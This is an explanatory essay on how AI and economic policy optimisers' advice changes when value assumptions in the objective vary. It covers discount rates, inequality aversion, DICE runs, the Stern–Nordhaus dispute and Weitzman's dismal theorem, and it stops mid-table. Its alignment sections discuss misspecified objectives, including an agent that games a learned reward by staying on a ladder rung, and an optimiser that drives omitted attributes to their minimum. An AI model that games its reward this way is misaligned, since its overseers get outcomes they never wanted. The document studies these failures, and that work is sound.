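# How stable AI policy advice is when its objective is uncertain

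## Objectives, value assumptions and what makes advice stable

Policy optimisation uses a computer to search a set of possible policies for the one that scores highest on a written measure of success. Economists have looked for the best climate policy in this way since the early 1990s, and AI systems can now do the searching. Somebody still has to write the measure first, which requires choices that data cannot settle, such as how much the welfare of people alive in 2126 should count today, or how much a dollar for a poor household should count against a dollar for a rich one. Careful people disagree about both. Advice is more stable the less the recommended policy, or the welfare it yields, changes when the measure varies within the range that such people can defend.

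### What an optimising adviser works from

An optimising adviser starts with a set of possible policies, such as every path a carbon price could follow from now to 2060. A model predicts what each path would do to incomes, emissions and temperature. The objective, meaning the whole function that the system maximises, including every weight and rate in it, then turns each predicted future into one number. The adviser calculates this number for each policy, or for as many as its computing power allows, and returns the policy with the highest number. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) describes AI systems in general as taking in data, maximising a single measurable objective and returning actions.

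An objective can contain value judgments that are easy to miss. *GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores carbon-price paths with fixed weights of 0.40 on warming, 0.30 on cost, and 0.15 each on unequal emissions between regions and on jumps in electricity prices. No measurement could show that the weight on warming should be 0.50 instead of 0.40.

That weight is a value assumption, a part of the objective that sets what matters and how much. A factual assumption is a part of the model that describes how the world works, such as how much damage a degree of warming does. Observation can in principle correct a factual assumption, even if that takes decades.

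Value assumptions include more than weights. Someone must first decide whose welfare to count, and Kasy lists citizens, residents, all living humans, future generations and animals as candidates. Someone must also choose the form of the objective. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British Treasury, point out that requiring well-being not to fall from one generation to the next is a separate criterion from maximizing the discounted total, and that small adjustments to the usual parameters cannot generally reproduce that requirement. Varying only the numbers in an objective therefore tests just part of the uncertainty about values, and possibly the easier part.

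### Adding up gains to different people

A social welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one number to maximise. The utilitarian version adds up each person's welfare. Others give priority to people who are badly off. Economists have not agreed on which function to use in policy.

A welfare weight is the number by which an analyst multiplies one person's or region's gains before adding them to everyone else's. For a small policy change, the change in social welfare is the sum of each person's gain or loss times that person's weight. Leaving out the weights amounts to choosing equal ones. As Kasy observes, in a study that simply totals euros, an extra euro for a billionaire counts as much as an extra euro for a starving person.

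Economists often derive the weights from a single parameter, inequality aversion (η, or eta), which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the recipient gets richer. In the usual formula, that value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −η. An extra dollar to someone who consumes ten times as much therefore counts for a tenth as much if η is 1 and a hundredth as much if η is 2. Both values of η are common in the literature.

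### Adding up gains at different times

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down a future benefit against the same benefit today. The present value of a benefit that arrives in t years is the benefit divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the rate. Over a century, small differences in the rate compound into large differences in present value. Preventing $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $370 today at 1%, $138 at 2%, $52 at 3% and $8 at 5%. Climate damage falls mostly in the far future, so advice on climate policy is sensitive to the rate. Kelleher (2017), in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, writes that a small change in the rate is enough to turn advice to go slow on emissions into advice to make immediate and costly cuts.

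Where does the rate come from? The standard answer is the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928:

r = ρ + η × g

Here r is the discount rate, and ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference, the part of the discount rate that marks down future welfare only because it is in the future. Inequality aversion, η, is defined above, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person.

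The rule follows from a particular social welfare function, in which a planner adds up the well-being of each year's average person, discounted at a rate of ρ a year. An extra dollar adds less to that sum the later it arrives, for two reasons. Pure time preference divides its value by (1 + ρ) for each year of delay. The average person also grows richer by a factor of (1 + g) each year, and η determines how much less an extra dollar is worth to a richer person. For rates of a few per cent, the two effects together reduce the dollar's value by roughly ρ + ηg a year. A project that costs a dollar today has to return more than that each year to raise the planner's total.

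*Discounting for climate change*, Greaves's survey of the arguments in ethics and economics, gives the inputs that economists have used. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, took ρ as 0.1%, η as 1 and g as 1.3%, which gives a rate of 0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4%. The American economist William Nordhaus took ρ as 1%, η as 2 and g as 2%, which gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5%. (Kelleher puts Nordhaus's rate nearer 6%.) The $1,000 of damage is worth about $249 today at Stern's rate and about $8 at 5%.

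Part of that gap comes from different growth forecasts, not different ethics. Growth is a factual assumption, though Greaves adds that its value is very uncertain. Nordhaus's rate falls from 5% to 3.6% if his formula uses Stern's growth figure, and Stern's rises from 1.4% to 2.1% if his uses Nordhaus's higher one. Growth therefore explains between 0.7 and 1.4 of the 3.6 percentage points between them, depending on which formula one starts from, and the value assumptions explain the rest. Caring equally about future people also doesn't guarantee a low rate. A 2005 French government report, also in Greaves's table, set ρ at zero and still arrived at 4%, because it combined an η of 2 with growth of 2%.

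Some parameters are hard to classify as values or facts. Some economists infer ρ and η from market rates of return, as though they were facts about behaviour, while others choose them by ethical argument. Freeman and Groom read the discounting rule itself ethically. They think it makes most sense as the rule of a planner acting for society, and least sense as a description of how a typical consumer behaves. Even on that reading, η sets both how much weight to give gains to richer future generations and how much to give gains to richer people alive at the same time. The standard discounting model leaves out the second role because it has only one average person in each year, a simplification Greaves calls far from innocuous.

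### Climate models and the price of a tonne

An integrated assessment model represents both the economy and the climate so that analysts can compare the costs and benefits of climate policy. Economic activity produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces what people can consume. A social welfare function then scores the resulting path of consumption. Most of the model consists of factual assumptions, and the value assumptions are in the social welfare function.

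The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. An analyst can calculate it by running a model with and without the extra tonne and discounting each year's difference in damage. Governments use the result to assess regulations. *What Is vs. What Should Be In Climate Policy*, a brief from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented American policy institute, illustrates this with the $51 a tonne that the Biden administration was then using. At that value, a rule that prevents a million tonnes of emissions is worth having if it costs less than $51 million. The brief advocates a policy position of its own, but its central complaint is fair that a figure in dollars per tonne looks like a measurement even though it depends on a discount rate that is partly a moral choice.

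Modellers know this, and many take a discount rate from another source and then test alternatives. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the average rate recommended in a survey of economists as its main rate and repeats the analysis with three others, including the average rate that philosophers recommend.

A change in values can also look like a change in facts. Freeman and Groom show that lowering the discount rate on a future benefit is mathematically the same as raising the estimate of the benefit. Lowering the rate from 3% to 2% for damage a century away has the same effect as multiplying the damage estimate by about 2.7. Someone who sees only the final present value cannot tell which change the analyst made.

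### Three things that can be stable

An invented example shows why "is the advice stable?" has more than one answer. A government must choose one of three options. It can do nothing, run a small programme that costs $5 today and prevents $1,000 of damage in 100 years, or run a large programme that costs $100 today and prevents $2,000 of damage in 100 years. The table gives the net present value of each option in dollars.

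| Discount rate | Do nothing | Small programme | Large programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 365 | 639 |
| 2% | 0 | 133 | 176 |
| 3% | 0 | 47 | 4 |
| 5% | 0 | 3 | −85 |

The recommended action is the option that ranks first. Here, that is the large programme at rates of 1% and 2% and the small one at 3% and 5%. The recommendation switches at a rate of about 2.4%.

The ranking, meaning the full order of the options, can change while the recommended action stays the same. Between 3% and 5%, the small programme remains first, but the large one falls from second place to last, below doing nothing. That would matter a good deal to a government that had ruled out the small programme for some other reason and was choosing between the remaining options.

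Regret is the welfare lost, judged by one objective, from following the policy that is best under another. To compute it, score both policies with the objective doing the judging and subtract. Suppose the right rate is 1% and the adviser used 3%. It recommends the small programme, and the loss is about $275. Suppose the right rate is 2% instead. The recommendation is still wrong, but now it costs only $43. Close to the switching point the loss almost vanishes: an adviser set to 2.3% and another set to 2.5% give opposite advice, yet whichever is mistaken costs the government roughly $10 or less. Counting how often the recommendation flips would treat all these errors alike. (The comparison is easy here because every objective in the example measures in today's dollars. Objectives with different values of η measure welfare on different scales, and an analyst has to convert them to a common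 unit before comparing regrets.)

The table also shows that an option's value can change a lot without changing the choice. The large programme's value drops from $639 to $176 between 1% and 2%, but it is the best option in both cases. A choice from a short list depends only on which option is ahead, so the values can move a long way before one option overtakes another. Similarly, the decision to approve or reject a regulation that costs $20 a ton is the same whether the social cost of carbon is $51 or $25. But if the government sets a carbon tax equal to the social cost of carbon, halving the estimate halves the tax. Evidence that the social cost of carbon is unstable is therefore strong evidence that carbon taxes set this way are unstable, but much weaker evidence that the decision on a given regulation is.

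### Why this is a question in AI alignment

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want from them. A weak optimiser can give bad advice because it failed to find the best policy. Better search fixes this, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the objective, and a perfect optimiser carries all of those into its advice. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) shows formally that a system can be close to the best possible on its written objective while its error against the goal its developers had in mind is arbitrarily large. In the model of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), a system that settles on a best state for an incomplete objective drives whatever the objective leaves out to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on the missing items could have gone to the items that are included.

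Formal work on AI government, like climate economics, has to choose a discount factor and a social welfare function. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) defines an autonomous agent as aligned if and only if it always acts to maximise expected future discounted social welfare. This definition depends on both choices, so two agents with different discount factors could each count as aligned and recommend different policies. The paper justifies discounting on the grounds that people prefer immediate rewards, which uses a fact about people's impatience in place of a judgement about how much later generations should count.

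## When a small change in the objective changes the best policy

How much two such agents would disagree depends on both the gap between their discount factors and the shape of the costs and benefits. A discount factor is the present value of one dollar of future benefit. At a discount rate of 2% a year, it is about 0.138 for a benefit a century away.

### Jumps and smooth responses

Suppose a government can cut emissions by any amount x up to some maximum. Each unit costs k dollars now and prevents B dollars of damage in 100 years. If the discount factor is D, the net benefit is (BD − k)x. Because this is linear in x, the government should cut as much as it can when BD is greater than k, and nothing when BD is less than k.

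The advice therefore jumps from nothing to everything as D passes k/B, and changes in D that don't cross that point have no effect. With B at $1,000 and k at $80, the jump comes at a rate of about 2.6%. As in the earlier choice between a small and a large programme, the loss from a wrong choice is small near the switching point, because it is proportional to the difference between the true value of BD and k.

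Yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty have the same structure. Suppose a false flood warning does 1 unit of harm and a missed flood does 4. The best rule is to warn when the probability of a flood is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a missed flood does 9 units of harm, the cutoff falls to 10%, so a 15% forecast that was too low to justify a warning is now high enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyzes this kind of decision and compares two ways of building the harms into an AI system. Developers can train the system to predict probabilities and apply the cutoff afterwards, or they can weight the two errors differently during training and use a standard cutoff of 50%.

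In a frictionless setting, weighting the errors during training gives the same decisions as applying the weights afterwards through the cutoff. But real training adds penalties on complexity, which pull predictions towards the middle by an amount that does not scale with the weights. Changing the weights in training therefore changes what the system learns to distinguish, as well as the effective cutoff. If a 5% case and a 30% case come out with nearly the same score, moving the cutoff later cannot separate them. Gans proves that applying the weights afterwards is at least as good for any decision that maximises expected utility, provided that weighting the errors in training reduces the marginal value of better information. He shows that this condition can fail under some common weightings. Weighting the errors in training can also be better when people find it hard to apply the right cutoff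 themselves.

Abatement usually gets more expensive as a government does more of it, because the cheapest cuts come first. Suppose that the total cost of cutting x units is ½cx², where c sets how fast the cost of the next unit rises. The net benefit is now

BDx − ½cx²

The next unit is worth BD and costs cx. The government should keep cutting until the two are equal, which gives x* = BD/c. The best policy now moves smoothly, in proportion to the discount factor. (If c is very small, a slight change in D moves x* a long way, and the response starts to resemble a jump.)

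Putting x* back into the net benefit gives the most that the government can gain, B²D²/2c. An adviser who uses the wrong factor D′ recommends BD′/c, which yields B²DD′/c − B²D′²/2c. Subtracting this from the attainable gain leaves the regret:

Loss = B²(D − D′)²/2c

The loss as a share of the attainable gain is (1 − D′/D)². B and c cancel, so the share depends only on the ratio of the two factors. The table applies the formula to benefits 100 years away, with B at $1,000 and c at $10.

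| Right rate | Rate used | Units cut | Attainable gain ($) | Gain achieved ($) | Loss ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 13.8 | 953 | 953 | 0 |
| 2% | 3% | 5.2 | 953 | 583 | 370 |
| 3% | 3% | 5.2 | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| 3% | 2% | 13.8 | 135 | −234 | 370 |

Using 3% when 2% is right costs the government $370. The reverse mistake costs the same, because the formula squares the gap between the two factors, but the attainable gain is smaller when 3% is right. The first mistake therefore loses about 39% of the attainable gain, while the second loses about 2.7 times the attainable gain and leaves the government worse off than if it had done nothing.

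Small errors lose little because the net benefit is almost flat near its peak. At x*, the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, so buying slightly too many or too few loses little on each. Further from x*, each extra or missing unit loses more than the one before, so the total loss grows faster than the error. Using 2.1% when 2% is right loses under 1% of the gain, while an error ten times as large loses more than forty times as much. Shortening the period from 100 years to 10 also reduces the loss from confusing 2% with 3% to under 1%.

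Cutting emissions too little can lose at most the whole gain from the best policy, since the worst case is doing nothing, but the loss from cutting too much has no such limit. Once D′ is more than twice D, acting on the advice is worse than doing nothing, and a discount rate about 0.7 percentage points too low is enough to cause this over a century. This doesn't show that governments should lean towards high rates, because the model assumes that each unit of abatement prevents the same damage. If damage accelerates as emissions accumulate, the loss from cutting too little is larger than the formula implies.

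### A carbon tax in one line

In the abatement model, a government could also reach x* by taxing each unit of emissions at BD, the present value of the damage it does. Full climate models usually need a computer to find the equivalent tax. The economists Mikhail Golosov, John Hassler, Per Krusell and Aleh Tsyvinski derived a version that fits on one line, in *Optimal Taxes on Fossil Fuel in General Equilibrium* (2014):

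Tax per tonne of carbon = Y × θ × [0.2/(1 − β) + 0.314/(1 − 0.9772β)]

Here Y is the world's output over a decade, θ is the share of output that one more tonne of carbon in the air destroys, and β is the discount factor for a decade of pure time preference. The bracket accounts for how long an emitted tonne of carbon stays in the air. A fifth stays more or less permanently, about 31% leaves slowly, with a half-life of 300 years, and the rest is gone within the first decade.

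With output of $70 trillion a year and the paper's main damage estimate, Y × θ is roughly $17, the damage a tonne of carbon does in each decade it stays in the air. The bracket is the number of those decades, discounted for delay and reduced for the carbon that has left the air. At a pure rate of time preference of 1.5% a year, the bracket equals 3.4 and the tax is about $57 a tonne of carbon. At 0.1%, the rate Stern used, the bracket equals almost 30 and the tax is about $500. Per tonne of carbon dioxide, which weighs 3.67 times as much as the carbon in it, the two taxes are about $16 and $135.

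The tax changes smoothly with the discount rate, but it still differs almost ninefold between two rates that economists have defended. Most of that difference comes from the fifth of emitted carbon that stays in the atmosphere permanently. Its term, 0.2/(1 − β), grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero, because the undiscounted total of permanent damage is infinite.

The formula is short because it relies on strong assumptions, the most important being that inequality aversion η is 1. In the model, climate damage grows with the economy, but the value of an extra dollar falls at the same rate, so the tax does not depend on growth. If η is 2, the two effects no longer cancel, and the tax also depends on growth forecasts.

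### Decisions that unfold in steps

Governments rarely set a policy once and never revise it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it a numerical score called a reward, deals with such sequences of choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give the standard formulation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At each step the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A policy here is a rule for choosing the action in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where each reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and γ (gamma) is the discount factor for one step.

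Suppose a system can choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 after five steps. Waiting is worth 3γ^5, which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.80. The system should therefore take the 1 if γ is 0.79, where waiting is worth 0.92, and wait if γ is 0.81, where waiting is worth 1.05. Choosing wrongly loses little when γ is close to 0.80, as with the linear abatement problem. But if the correct γ is 0.99, a system trained with 0.79 gives up a reward worth 2.85 to collect 1.

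The rewards themselves may also be wrong. Suppose that the written rewards and the right ones differ by at most ε (epsilon) at any step. How much can a system lose by optimising the written ones? Follow any single policy and score it both ways. The scores differ by at most ε now, εγ at the next step, εγ² at the one after, and so on, which adds up to ε/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the written rewards undervalue the truly best policy by that amount and overvalue the chosen policy by the same amount. The system chose the policy that scores highest on the written rewards, so its true shortfall can't exceed the sum of the two errors:

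Regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

The bound holds for every environment and every policy, but it grows as the discount rate falls. With yearly steps and a discount rate of 5%, it limits the total loss to 42 times ε, the largest error in any one year. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 2,000 times ε. This is not alarming when good policies steadily earn more than bad ones, because the difference in their total rewards also grows with the horizon, and the loss never averages more than 2ε a year. But when most of what matters happens rarely, the bound can be larger than everything at stake and so guarantee nothing. For example, a policy that prevents one war in a century earns its reward in a single year, while a small error in scoring ordinary years counts a hundred times.

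The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that if the numbers of states and actions are finite, at least one policy is best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal. The value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the value curves of two policies cross only a finite number of times unless they are identical. Because the number of policies is also finite, there is some γ below 1 beyond which no curves cross and the best policy stays the same. In the example above, waiting for the 3 is Blackwell optimal because it is the best policy for every γ above 0.80.

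How much agreement this result guarantees depends on where the last crossing falls. If the payoff of 3 arrives after 500 yearly steps instead of five, only planners with a discount rate below about 0.2% agree to wait. The result also requires a finite list of policies. In the curved abatement model, the government can choose any x and the best x is different for every D, so no policy is best across a range of discount factors, however patient the planners are.

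### Objectives that leave something out

Giving an attribute slightly the wrong weight differs from leaving it out, and the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* makes the difference easy to calculate. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes people value, limit which combinations are feasible, and give the system an objective that includes only some of the attributes. Their running example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100.

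The best feasible total is 20, with every attribute at 5. If the developers give two of the attributes half their proper weight, the system shifts effort towards the other two and the total falls to about 19, a loss of 5%. If they leave the two out, and no attribute can go below zero, the total falls to about 14.1, a loss of 29%. Even then, a recommender that started from a total of 10 would have a higher total after the optimisation.

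The loss stays moderate here because the neglected attributes can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without such a floor, the loss can be arbitrarily large, and they give the exact conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, a system that keeps optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually brings people's welfare below any given level, whichever attributes the developers included.

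Policy objectives routinely omit things, so it matters whether the theorem's conditions hold. A system that chooses a carbon price can't directly drive biodiversity or public trust to their minimum, and the theorem describes where unlimited optimisation ends if nobody intervenes. Reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference questioned how well its results apply to current real-world settings. The paper offers two remedies. If the system can hold every omitted attribute at its present level, any gain on the written objective is a real gain. If people can revise the objective often enough, and the system doesn't waste resources, they can direct it step by step towards what currently matters most. Both remedies assume that somebody can observe the omitted attributes, or at least notice what currently matters most.

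An objective can also include too much. People may eat vegetables because they enjoy them, or only because they want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when an objective gives a small reward to something that people value only for what it leads to. Its example has three states. The system spends most of its time in a common state, with a reward of 0. From there it can try to reach an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, and then a goal state, with a reward of M, after which it returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, with a reward of −1 at every step.

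Suppose M is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 1,000. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of about 0.1 a step. Now suppose the written objective gives the intermediate state a reward of 0.2 instead of −1, because people were pleased to see the system get there. Under that objective, staying in the intermediate state earns 0.2 a step, about twice what moving on earns, so the system stays there forever. Its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average. An error of 1.2 in an objective whose main reward is 100 has led the system to choose the worst policy instead of the best.

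Marklund and colleagues prove a general version of this for their three states. They measure the confusion as the share of the written reward that reflects what a state leads to instead of the state's own worth. However small that share is, the system does as badly as possible if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. The reward-perturbation bound gives no useful guarantee here because the error, unlike the goal, repeats at every step.

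The same paper explains the jump geometrically. Each policy divides time between the three states, and the average reward is a weighted sum of those shares. The possible divisions form a region with flat sides, so the weighted sum is highest at a corner, as it was when abatement had constant costs. When the system can visit the goal only rarely, the region is a very thin triangle, and a small change in the rewards is enough to move the best policy from one corner to another. All sequential problems with a finite number of states have this structure, so their best policies tend to jump.

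The theorem covers only this one example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version to future work. They expect problems wherever valuable states are hard to revisit and the unrewarding states leading to them are easy to stay in. There is some evidence for this from a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward stopped on the top rung and stayed there. A similar problem arises in policy when a training programme gets credit for enrolment but its aim is employment. The later discussion of inferring objectives covers whether people's choices reveal enough to separate ends from means.

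### When the worst outcomes decide

In the usual formula with η, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which the models so far have not accounted for. The American economist Martin Weitzman showed how much can depend on this in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His model has two periods, the present and a time roughly two centuries away. People do not know what future consumption will be or how widely the possibilities are spread, and they have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations. Weitzman asked how much consumption they should give up now to deliver one extra unit, with certainty, to the future.

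His answer, which he named the dismal theorem, is that no finite amount is enough. Disasters are rare, so a finite record contains little evidence about how likely the worst ones are. Once people allow for their uncertainty about the spread of outcomes, the distribution has a fat tail, meaning the probability of an extreme outcome shrinks slowly as the outcome gets worse. The value of an extra dollar rises much faster than the probability falls. Each step further into the tail therefore adds more to the total than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

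An infinite answer isn't useful, so Weitzman made it finite by setting a minimum level of consumption. He based this minimum on the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. Economists estimate a similar rate for individuals, the value of a statistical life, from what people pay to reduce their risk of death. If η is 2, a societal rate of 100 times current consumption gives a minimum of about 1% of current consumption, and a rate of 1,000 times gives about 0.1%.

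The choice between those two numbers changes the result a hundredfold. A dollar at the higher floor is worth about 10,000 dollars today, and at the lower floor about a million. A one-in-10,000 chance of ending up at the floor therefore adds about $1 to what people should pay now for a sure future dollar in the first case, and about $100 in the second. Pure time preference reduces both figures by the same proportion. Weitzman thought one could at best estimate such a rate to within a factor of ten. Under the theorem, the price of a sure future dollar grows without bound as that rate rises, whatever the discount rate.

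William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, and *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) gives the reasons. Fat tails alone do not make expected welfare infinitely negative. In his simplified version, the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k, and expected welfare is finite as long as η is less than k + 2. If k is 1.5, welfare is finite at an η of 3.4 and infinitely negative at 3.6. Records of past collapses in consumption suggested to him that the tail is too thin for the theorem to apply.

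Nordhaus also thought the welfare function itself was implausible when consumption is near zero. Under the usual function with η above 1, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would reduce consumption to nothing, even if the chance of an impact is one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like that, and few people would say that one should. He also objected that the theorem doesn't include policy. If a government can't affect the very worst outcomes, they have no bearing on what it should choose, even if they make expected welfare infinitely bad.

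Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, addressed the objection about policy by adding a policy to the model. If people can send consumption to the future with certainty, the best amount to send is finite, even though the first unit is infinitely valuable. Climate policy can't do this with certainty, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of abatement policies. Abatement only changes how likely catastrophe is. Millner therefore let abatement spending alter the tail of the temperature distribution and asked when the calculation still gives a finite answer.

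The calculation gives a finite answer only if η is below 1.5, assuming a published estimate of the temperature tail and damage that rises with the square of warming, as in Nordhaus's model. With the steeper damage function that Weitzman preferred, η has to be below about 1.15. At η = 1 the calculation works normally. At η = 2, if abatement leaves the thickness of the tail unchanged, every policy has infinitely negative welfare, and a limiting argument can single out only the policy of spending everything on abatement. This threshold is more drastic than the one in the linear abatement problem, because regret does not shrink to zero as η approaches it from either side.

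Millner agrees with Nordhaus about the welfare function. Other functions, whose value stays finite as consumption falls to zero, give finite answers even with fat tails, and for a plausible range of parameters they make the advice fairly insensitive to the tail. But Weitzman had already pointed out that any way of removing the infinity leaves a large number whose size depends on the method. Someone still has to choose the function, and asking people how much they would pay to avoid a catastrophe may not settle the choice. Millner shows that adding up individuals' preferences can produce a social welfare function in which catastrophe is infinitely bad even when no individual sees it that way, because a vanishingly small group of very risk-averse people can dominate the total.

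## Climate models run with different discount rates

The simplest test of a full climate model is to change only the discounting and compare the resulting policy recommendations. Economists have done this most often with DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which William Nordhaus first built around 1990 and has revised several times since.

### How DICE arrives at a carbon price

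DICE treats the world as one economy run by a single imaginary planner. In every five-year period the planner chooses how much output to invest instead of consuming, and what share of greenhouse gas emissions to prevent. Everything else follows from equations, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, set out for the version called DICE-2023. Each period goes as follows:

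1. Capital and labour produce the world's output.
2. Output causes emissions, minus the share that the planner prevents.
3. Emissions add to the greenhouse gases in the air, and the temperature rises over the following decades.
4. Warming destroys part of output. The loss grows with the square of the temperature, from about 3% of output at 3 °C to 12.5% at 6 °C.
5. Preventing emissions uses up another part. In 2020, preventing all of them would have cost about 11% of output, and preventing half would have cost under 2%.
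6. The planner consumes some of what remains and invests the rest, which adds to the next period's capital.

The objective then converts each period's consumption per person into well-being using an η of 1.5, multiplies it by the population, discounts the result at a ρ of 1% a year, and adds up all the periods. A solver adjusts the paths of investment and abatement until it finds no change that raises the total.

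The carbon price comes from the abatement path. Companies that pay a price on emissions cut them until the next tonne costs as much to prevent as to emit, so the price that produces a given cut equals the cost of the last tonne prevented. In DICE this is

Price = B × μ^1.6

where μ is the share of emissions prevented and B is the cost of replacing the very last of the fossil fuels, about $570 a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2040. The planner in the standard run prevents 32% of emissions that year, which gives a price of about $92. (Barrage and Nordhaus report $90, from unrounded figures.)

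The discount rate is used only to score outcomes, but it affects every choice the planner makes. A planner with a lower rate spends more to prevent damage far in the future, but also invests more in ordinary capital. That investment makes the economy larger and raises emissions until abatement catches up.

### The Stern Review and Nordhaus's reply

The 2006 Stern Review called for strong cuts in emissions. *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2007) put these cuts at about 3% a year, starting almost immediately, whereas most economic models had supported a gradual start. The Stern Review valued the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $85, and equated the total damage from unchecked climate change with losing at least 5% of world output, and possibly 20%, now and forever. Earlier studies had put the damage at around 1% of future output, according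 to *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008).

Critics soon objected to the Review's discount rate, but Tol and Yohe (2006) also argued that the Review counted risk twice and assumed that people would stay equally vulnerable to the climate for two centuries or more. Those last two disputes are about facts and method, so comparing Stern's headline numbers with Nordhaus's doesn't isolate the effect of values.

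Nordhaus isolated the effect of discounting by putting Stern's parameters into his DICE model. His own version at the time used a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2, so with growth of 2% a year the discount rate was 5.5%. This gave a best carbon price for 2015 of about $35 a tonne of carbon, or roughly $10 a tonne of carbon dioxide. With Stern's ρ of 0.1% and η of 1, and the rest of the model unchanged, the price rose about tenfold, to roughly $360 a tonne of carbon, or about $98 a tonne of carbon dioxide, close to the Stern Review's own figure. The same model could therefore support either a slow start or something like Stern's programme, depending on two numbers in the objective.

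A further run showed that a low ρ alone was not enough to keep the carbon price high. Nordhaus kept ρ at 0.1% but raised η to about 3, so that the model's rate of return again matched market returns, and the carbon price fell almost to its original level. His explanation of Stern's recommendations changed accordingly. The first version of his critique, *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2006), traced them to a near-zero social discount rate. The published version, *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2007), traced them to a near-zero rate of time discounting "combined with a specific utility function", of which η is a parameter.

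### The argument over η

The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta (2006) accepted Stern's near-zero ρ but objected mainly to the η of 1, which he thought gave too little weight to the poor. Because the Review assumed that later generations would be richer, a higher η would reduce the sacrifice required of the present generation.

He supported this with a calculation about saving. Suppose savings always earn 4% a year and are the only source of growth. Under the Ramsey rule, consumption should then grow at (4 − ρ)/η per cent a year. Saving all income would make wealth grow at 4%, so the best share of income to save is the growth rate of consumption divided by 4. With Stern's values, that share is 3.9/4, or 97.5%, at a time when Britain saved about 15%. Raising η to 2 lowers the share to 49%, and raising it to 3 lowers it to about 33%.

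The Cato Institute (2006), an American libertarian think tank, cited the 97.5% as proof that treating generations equally is absurd, though Dasgupta had agreed with the Review about equal treatment. His result also depends heavily on leaving out technical progress. In a standard growth model, new technology also raises incomes, and the return on capital falls as capital accumulates. If capital earns 30% of income and incomes grow at Stern's 1.3% a year, the best long-run saving rate with his ρ and η is 0.3 × 1.3/1.4, or about 28%, which is high but not absurd.

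Weitzman, too, objected to both parameters. His rough guesses of 2% for ρ, 2 for η and 2% for growth give a discount rate of 6%, compared with Stern's 1.4%. Damage a century away is worth about 85 times as much today at Stern's rate as at Weitzman's. A good part of this difference comes from η alone. With Stern's ρ and growth forecast, raising η from 1 to 2 increases the rate from 1.4% to 2.7% and reduces the present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years from $249 to about $70. Weitzman still thought that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons, since the danger of catastrophe could justify strong action even at a higher rate.

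Stern defended his ρ on moral grounds, according to Yohe's (2010) review of Stern's later book, and his team published a sensitivity analysis as a postscript to the Review. On η, he replied that a higher value must also apply between rich and poor people alive today. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 25 times as much to someone with a fifth of the income. A government should then take money from the richer person even if 96% of it is lost on the way to the poorer one. Few governments act as though they believe this, so anyone who uses an η of 2 to justify modest climate policy has to explain why it doesn't also justify enormous transfers to the poor.

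### The same comparison in DICE-2023

Nordhaus has since moved partway towards a lower rate. The standard settings of DICE-2023, which he and Lint Barrage chose to match market returns, give an average discount rate of 3.9% a year between 2020 and 2100. Under those settings, the best policy limits warming in 2100 to 2.7 °C, and the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $53 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

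Barrage and Nordhaus also ran the model at five constant rates, adjusting ρ and η to produce each one. The table gives the results in 2019 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon, 2020 ($) | Carbon price, 2040 ($) | Emissions prevented, 2030 | Emissions prevented, 2050 | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 58 | 19% | 30% | 3.0 |
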